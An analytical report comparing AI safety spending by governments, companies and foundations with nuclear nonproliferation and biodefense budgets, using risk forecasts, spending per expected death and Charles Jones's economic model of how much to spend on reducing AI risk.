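Private donors pay for much more AI safety work than governments do. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide to the field's donors, lists gifts of roughly $550 million in 2025 and forecasts about $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 forecast. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is expected to direct $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation $250 million.

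Many of these figures are best guesses. The Longview estimate doubles the amount Longview directed in the first half of 2026. The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation is based on $130 million of grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes. Some money also appears twice, when one funder gives through another.

AI companies' own spending is harder to estimate. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* puts it at $400 million to $700 million in 2025, growing by 40% to 50% a year, but this is a rough guess rather than a total from company accounts. The estimate also includes training models on human feedback, which makes products more useful as well as safer. The same source puts charitable spending in 2025 at $150 million to $250 million, less than half of what the donor guide lists.

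This objection narrows the gap more than the other three. If these estimates are roughly right, companies, foundations and governments together spent between $1.1 billion and $1.4 billion on AI safety in 2025. NNSA's FY2026 nonproliferation account is about twice as large. If spending grows as expected, the AI total would reach $2.5 billion to $3.0 billion in 2026, slightly more than the nonproliferation account and about nine or ten times CTR's budget. DARPA's budget would still be around one and a half times the AI total.

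However, charitable money also pays for work outside the narrow definition, including policy research, training courses, events and career changes. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also includes work on the welfare of AI systems in its AI safety funding. Open Philanthropy gave only about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. If a quarter of the $1.8 billion goes to research and testing, governments and foundations together will spend about $600 million under the narrow definition in 2026, compared with four times that in the nonproliferation account.

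Counting private money only for AI safety also skews the comparison. Arms companies pay for some of their own research, and foundations support work on nuclear security. Including that money would raise the defense totals, though probably not by enough to restore a hundredfold gap.

The private money has other weaknesses as a substitute for public budgets. Nearly three-quarters of the charitable total in 2025 came from one funder, which could change its priorities. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have long been in the field, and that AI's growing prominence has not yet brought in many new donors.

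The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its money is not independent of the industry. Companies' own tests are even less independent, and outsiders can't always check the results. Private spending therefore greatly narrows the gap in total effort, but not the gap in independent public testing.

### How quickly new agencies can grow

A small budget may make sense for an agency that couldn't spend a large one well. A new institute has to recruit specialists whom private companies pay more, set up secure computers and decide which tests are worth doing. CTR's slow start supports this argument, as does the fact that NIST left a quarter of its AI money uncommitted in FY2025.

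AISI's parent department, DSIT, also spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024/25, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025). That is 12 times AISI's planned annual budget. Most of DSIT's work has nothing to do with AI safety, so the underspend is weak evidence that AISI would struggle to use more money. It may be better evidence that DSIT could have afforded a larger AISI.

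Older agencies also leave money uncommitted. DTRA had 21% of its resources uncommitted at the end of FY2025, not far below the share for NIST's AI work. Some of DTRA's appropriations last more than a year, so leftover money doesn't necessarily mean an agency has too much.

Dstl, Britain's defense research laboratory, shows that a large laboratory can grow quickly. Its income rose by 48% in three years, to a record £1,102 million in 2023/24. The average increase was about £120 million a year, twice AISI's annual budget. Outside companies, universities and other suppliers did just over half of the work by value in 2023/24. When the ministry cut back the next year, Dstl's spending on outside work and purchases fell by 26%, while its staff costs rose slightly.

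Unlike a new institute, though, Dstl already had thousands of employees when it began to grow. UK Defence Innovation started with at least £400 million a year, but it wasn't entirely new either, because the government created it by merging existing units.

AISI could use a similar approach by giving more money to outside researchers. Its Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applications. Funding another 60 projects of the same average size would cost at most £27 million, almost half of AISI's annual budget, and AISI would not need to hire many more testers. Only AISI and its reviewers know whether the next 60 proposals were good enough.

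Private funders face the same problem. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville 2026) models how much new charitable money could reach AI safety over the next decade and how much the field could use well. It cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that charitable spending across all causes could reach $37 billion to $100 billion a year. If AI safety received 6% of the low figure or 2% of the high one, its funding would match the entire nonproliferation account. At that level, a shortage of good projects and trained people could limit the field more than a shortage of money.

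None of this makes the existing gap smaller, but it could justify part of the gap for a few years. Even if CAISI's budget doubled every year from $10 million, which would be very fast for a government agency, it would take five years to pass CTR's FY2026 budget and eight to pass the nonproliferation account. But a limit on how fast CAISI could grow can't explain why its budget hardly grew at all in its first three years.

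### Classified work

Governments may also do AI safety work in secret, especially when they test whether a model can help with weapons or cyber attacks. Even fairly small hidden spending would lower the highest ratios. If American agencies secretly spent $14 million a year on such tests, the nonproliferation account would be 100 times the total of that spending and CAISI's budget, instead of 237 times CAISI's budget alone.

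Bringing the ratio down to 10 would take about $227 million of secret spending, almost as much as the $242 million the administration proposed for all of DARPA's AI research in FY2026. The American defense and intelligence budgets could include that much, but there is no public evidence that they do.

Some spending on both sides of the comparison is secret. The Department of War's security cooperation budget, which lists CTR, excludes classified programs, including some support for special forces fighting terrorism. If the secret amounts were proportional to the public ones, the ratios would stay the same.

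Some classified AI testing is already counted on the defense side, because the nonproliferation account pays for NNSA's planned evaluations of advanced models. If those evaluations cost $13 million a year, which is only a guess, moving them to the AI side would reduce the ratio between the two FY2027 requests from 89 to 59.

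## Spending measured against the size of each threat

Congress gave nuclear nonproliferation $2,367 million for FY2026, about 16 times the $146 million a year that governments worldwide spend on AI safety under the narrow definition. That gap would make sense if nuclear weapons were about 16 times as dangerous as AI. One way to check is to divide each budget by the number of deaths to expect from the threat in an average year:

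*Spending per expected death = annual spending ÷ (chance of a catastrophe in a year × deaths if it happens)*

Suppose a threat has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people. That is an average of 100,000 expected deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody dies. A government that spends $1 billion a year on the threat spends $10,000 per expected death.

A low figure shows that a threat gets little money for its size, but not that more money would help. The figure would be the same whether the $1 billion removed half of the danger or none of it, so it doesn't measure the cost of saving a life.

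### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The budgets are fairly well known, so most of the uncertainty is in the probabilities. The best starting point is a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, because it covered all three threats. Its 169 participants were either specialists in one of the risks or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others.

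Because the organizers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, they rewarded participants on the long-range questions for predicting what the other participants would answer. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000.

| Median forecast by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk |
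|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The AI figures come from a post Hadshar wrote with the organizers, and the specialists' pathogen figures come from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. Only the first column can be compared across threats, because the same superforecasters judged every threat, while a different group of specialists judged each one. Some of those groups were small, with 30 AI specialists and 12 nuclear specialists. The organizers asked about engineered pathogens only in a separate survey after the tournament, because their funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas.

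The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. The AI specialists were far more worried than the superforecasters, and months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens. This makes the ratio between the estimates for two threats somewhat more trustworthy than either estimate alone.

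The specialists may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in such risks. About half of the specialists dropped out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. That removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower numbers, though accuracy three years ahead may be a poor guide to accuracy 78 years ahead.

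### What AI researchers think

A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (January 2024), asked people who build AI. In late 2023, a team led by Katja Grace wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 answered.

One version of the main question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. In the journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

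Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the survey. Many people suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's reply to such criticisms, points out that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who began the survey reached its last page. Researchers who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but people who have hardly thought about a subject may not have useful opinions on it.

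The survey's 5% is hard to convert into expected deaths because it covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and respondents didn't say how much of it was extinction. If all of it were extinction, and the risk were spread over a century, AI would cause about 4 million expected deaths a year, several times more than the tournament's catastrophe forecasts imply.

### Later studies of nuclear and biological risk

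Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters on nuclear risk for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* Participants typically spent nine hours on the questions. The median expert saw a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, or about 0.25% a year. The median superforecaster saw a 1% chance, or about 0.05% a year. The tournament used a much higher threshold of more than 800 million deaths, so the study can't show whether opinion has changed since 2022.

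In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the study reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. By the experts' reasoning, the 1.5% estimate has been the relevant one for more than a year.

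### What had changed by 2026

The newest AI forecasts come from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the risk of a catastrophe, as defined in the tournament, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

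| Median expert's forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

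Estimates of the risk over the century have changed less than the near-term ones. The tournament's AI specialists put the century risk at 12% in 2022, and the 2026 panel's experts put it at 10% even if progress is rapid. For the period to 2030, the specialists gave a 0.35% chance in 2022, or about 0.04% a year. The 2026 experts gave 1% in the rapid scenario with only four and a half years left, or about 0.2% a year, which is five times as high. In the slow scenario, the yearly chance is less than half the 2022 figure.

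There are good reasons to lean toward the rapid scenario. In April and May 2026, the same panel's experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also found that experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's effect on society since summer 2025, and that superforecasters had raised theirs more.

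Other recent surveys include much smaller disasters. The panel's median expert estimated a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. In another study, reported by the University of Queensland (2026), experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic if nobody acted over the next five years. But the study's definition of a catastrophe included a loss of more than $100 billion or a collapse of democracy and civil rights, as well as a million deaths. Neither result can be converted into expected deaths.

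### The result for AI, nuclear and biological threats

The calculation below uses the 2026 panel's slow and rapid scenarios as the low and high estimates for AI. For the other two threats, it uses forecasts from the tournament's superforecasters and specialists, because they used the same threshold for a catastrophe. With about 8.2 billion people in the world, that means at least 820 million deaths. The calculation assumes the same risk each year until 2100, so a 10% chance over 74.5 years becomes about 0.14% a year.

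| | AI | Nuclear | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget ($ million) | 146 | 2,367 | 1,118 |
| Chance by 2100, low to high | 2% to 10% | 4% to 8% | 0.8% to 3% |
| Chance per year | 0.027% to 0.14% | 0.052% to 0.11% | 0.010% to 0.039% |
| Expected deaths per year | 220,000 to 1.16 million | 430,000 to 870,000 | 84,000 to 320,000 |
| **Spending per expected death, low risk** | **$660** | **$5,500** | **$13,300** |
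| **Spending per expected death, high risk** | **$130** | **$2,700** | **$3,500** |

Nuclear nonproliferation gets about 8 times as much funding per expected death as AI safety if the low estimates of deaths are used for both, and about 21 times as much if the high estimates are used. The gap is smallest when the low estimate for AI is compared with the high estimate for nuclear weapons, but nonproliferation still gets four times as much. Biological defense gets at least 20 times as much per expected death as AI safety, whether both estimates are low or both are high.

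The size of each threat doesn't explain the 16-fold gap in public budgets. On the high estimates, AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so the gap per expected death is even wider. On the low estimates, nuclear weapons are about twice as dangerous as AI, which accounts for only a factor of about two.

The calculation may understate the gap for two reasons. It compares American programs with the AI safety budgets of several governments. It also counts every catastrophe as killing exactly 10% of humanity, which understates the threat from AI in particular, because forecasters think an AI catastrophe is much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone. Adding the tournament's extinction forecasts for both AI and nuclear weapons raises the ratio to about 19 for the superforecasters and 50 for the specialists.

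The nuclear column probably understates the gap too, because the nonproliferation budget addresses only part of the nuclear risk. Williams and colleagues' respondents thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely route to catastrophe, and NNSA's detectors and uranium removals do little to prevent one, though they do address the spread of weapons. The median expert saw a 25% chance that Iran would have nuclear weapons by 2030 and would have raised the overall forecast by half if it did. Counting only the expected deaths from risks the budget addresses would make nuclear spending per expected death even higher. If deterrence prevents wars, some warhead spending should be counted too.

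The biological column is the least reliable. It could be too high because some of the Pentagon money it counts is for chemical defense, or too low because it leaves out vaccines and disease surveillance for the public, which other budgets fund.

#### Deaths in smaller disasters

Spending per expected death depends heavily on the very largest disasters. If every nuclear catastrophe killed only 10 million people, the 2024 study's threshold for a catastrophe, the experts' estimated annual probability of 0.25% would mean 25,000 expected deaths a year, and nonproliferation spending would be about $95,000 per expected death.

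The same is true of pathogens. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what would happen if AI let many more science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it. In that case, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. At that death toll, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the institute's study would add about 17,000 expected deaths a year, far fewer than the 84,000 from the tournament's low estimate for engineered pathogens.

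These deaths are also hard to assign to one category, because an epidemic that a terrorist designs with a chatbot's help is both a biological and an AI catastrophe. Some of the 2026 panel's experts thought AI was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that one without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the older dangers were substantial on their own. An overlap of 17,000 deaths a year would hardly change the table, but the overlap could matter much more if AI also made the worst pandemics more likely.

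### How low the AI estimate must go

With $146 million for AI, the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would have to fall to 0.24% before spending per expected death was equal for AI and nuclear weapons, if the nuclear chance is 4%. If the nuclear chance is 8%, the AI forecast would have to fall to 0.49%. The panel's slow-progress forecast for AI is 2%, which is four to eight times as high.

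The break-even point moves with the money counted:

| AI spending counted | $ million a year | Break-even, nuclear chance 4% | Break-even, nuclear chance 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI alone | 10 | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| US government | 38 | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| Governments, narrow definition | 146 | 0.24% | 0.49% |
| Governments, broad definition | 334 | 0.55% | 1.1% |
| Governments, companies and foundations, 2026 forecast | about 2,750 | 4.4% | 8.8% |

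Some well-informed people put the risk below these levels. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, for a long structured debate. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. At 0.12%, governments already spend more per expected death on AI than on nuclear nonproliferation if such a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, but less if it would kill everyone.

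The last row matters more than the skeptics' views because including private money puts the break-even point within the range of the expert forecasts. On the low estimate, AI safety would get about twice as much per expected death as nuclear nonproliferation, and on the high estimates the two would be roughly level. The private total is very rough, though, and the nuclear side includes no private money. Even so, the claim that AI safety is underfunded relative to its danger is much stronger for public budgets than for public and private spending combined.

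### Jones's model of how much to spend

Comparing two budgets can't show whether either is large enough. The Stanford economist Charles Jones instead asks, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), what share of national income people would give up to lower their own risk of dying in an AI catastrophe.

Jones cites the value American agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones also points to Covid-19, when Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying away from shops and workplaces, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones argues only that people have accepted large costs to reduce risks of this size, not that the amount was right.

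#### Assumptions

In the baseline version, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, at a single moment ten years from now. Money can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, a second year's GDP half of what was left, and so on. If *G* is the total spent over the decade, measured in years of GDP, then:

*Remaining risk = 1% × (½ + ½ × 0.5^G)*

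People consume whatever they don't spend on safety. They value their remaining lives at $10 million, or about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000, with some reduction because they will be ten years older when the danger arrives. They place no value on future generations. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar is worth as much in safety as in consumption.

#### Results

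The answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. *G* is then 1.58, and the formula gives a remaining risk of 0.67%. Jones changed one assumption at a time to see how far the result moved:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
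| Preventing a death is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9 |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. In about 65% of the simulations, it was at least 1%, or roughly $290 billion a year in the United States. The worldwide public total of $146 million is about one two-thousandth of that. In a similar comparison, the newspaper DT Next put actual spending at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified.

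In a third of the simulations, though, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it, so even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the baseline, the first dollar buys about $4.20 worth. That value falls in proportion to the risk, so with the other assumptions unchanged, it drops below a dollar once the initial risk is under about 0.24%.

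The threshold falls between the two tournament groups' estimates. The superforecasters' estimates for extinction and for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity together imply that the average person has about a 0.07% chance of dying from AI in a given decade. The AI specialists' estimates imply about 0.5%. Under Jones's formula, recommended spending is zero at the lower probability and about 8% of GDP, or more than $2 trillion a year, at the higher one.

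A result of zero is weaker evidence against existing programs than it seems, because Jones assumes that spending the first 1% of a year's GDP removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk. That may be reasonable for a $290 billion effort, but a $10 million testing center could easily do better per dollar if it found one serious flaw before an AI model's release. Jones's model is useful for judging whether society should undertake a huge effort, but much less useful for judging small programs.

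#### Other economists

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner reach an even stronger conclusion. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, even at a risk of about 1%, which they associate with the prominent skeptic Yann LeCun. But they compare a world with the risk to one in which the spending has removed it completely. Jones's model is more useful for setting a budget because it allows for ineffective spending.

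*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a superintelligent AI with the wrong aims would harm people, without considering what it would gain by doing so. This is a fair criticism of the 1%, and anyone persuaded by it can use a smaller number in the formula. But Jones also has in mind the risk that comes from people, such as a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, and the criticism doesn't apply to that.

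### Probabilities without past cases

No AI system has ever caused a catastrophe on this scale, so any estimate of the probability rests on judgment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, with LeCun, who puts it near zero. Estimates this far apart may seem useless for setting budgets.

The wording of a question can also change people's estimates. When the tournament's organizers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among specialists and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested that.

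Nuclear forecasts have much the same weakness. The 81 years without a nuclear attack since 1945 rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 4%. Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe range from 0.05% to 0.25% a year, so the record fits all of them equally well. Earlier nuclear experts were often more pessimistic. In 2005, 79 specialists gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but their forecast had also made that the more likely outcome. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that formal models, war games and surveys of nuclear risk all have limits.

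The nuclear estimates seem to deserve somewhat more trust than the AI estimates, because nuclear experts know what the weapons do, who has them and how past crises ended, while AI experts have to guess at the abilities of systems that don't exist yet. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near term, where events could soon prove them wrong. It suggests that people on both sides of the debate may have been looking for confirmation of what they already believed. But a government that ignored the AI estimates altogether would in effect be treating the risk as zero, which very few experts defend.

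### Risks that are harder to reduce

Equal spending per expected death makes sense only if money works equally well against the risks from AI and nuclear weapons. In Jones's equations, when safety takes a small share of income, the best budget for a risk is proportional to the expected deaths multiplied by the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. To justify the present gap in public spending, that percentage would have to be 8 to 21 times as large for nuclear risk as for AI risk.

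For nuclear weapons, there is some evidence on effectiveness. Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters about a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought the network would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter and had a 15% chance of being adopted, or 25% if $500 million were spent promoting it. Multiplying that 10-point increase by the one-quarter cut and the 5% risk of catastrophe gives a reduction of 0.125 percentage points. With at least 10 million lives at stake, the spending would prevent 12,500 expected deaths, at $40,000 per death. The superforecasters' more cautious answers give about $420,000 per death.

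These are estimates of the cost of saving a life, unlike the figures in the earlier table, and both are far below the $10 million per life that American agencies use. They are rough because they come from multiplying several medians together. They also concern diplomacy rather than the detectors and uranium removal that NNSA pays for.

No comparable estimate exists for AI safety, and it is unclear whether more spending would help much. Alignment may be so hard that another billion dollars would change little, and researchers may be unable to tell whether their methods work on systems more capable than any they have tested. On the other hand, the University of Queensland reports that the number of AI risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5 when experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical precautions. Those experts evidently think much of the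 danger is avoidable.

Some of the most effective precautions may cost governments very little. Experts in the 2025 biological study estimated that the yearly risk of a large epidemic would rise to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They estimated that it would fall back to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Companies would bear most of the cost of both measures. A government can therefore make a serious effort against a threat on a small budget if it uses its legal powers.

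### The first dollars

Older fields have usually funded their best ideas already, while a field with little money can still start with them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, has probably removed most of the uranium that was easy to reach. If this pattern holds, an extra $10 million would do more for AI safety than for nuclear nonproliferation, even if both threats were the same size.

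However, the second $10 million may be much less useful than the first if a new field can't find enough trained people. The argument therefore supports increasing AI safety budgets and then checking the results, rather than moving straight to equal spending per expected death. Equal spending would mean a public AI safety budget of $1.2 billion on the low estimates and $3.1 billion on the high ones.

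The tournament's participants made a similar distinction when asked to divide money among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second in their final answers.
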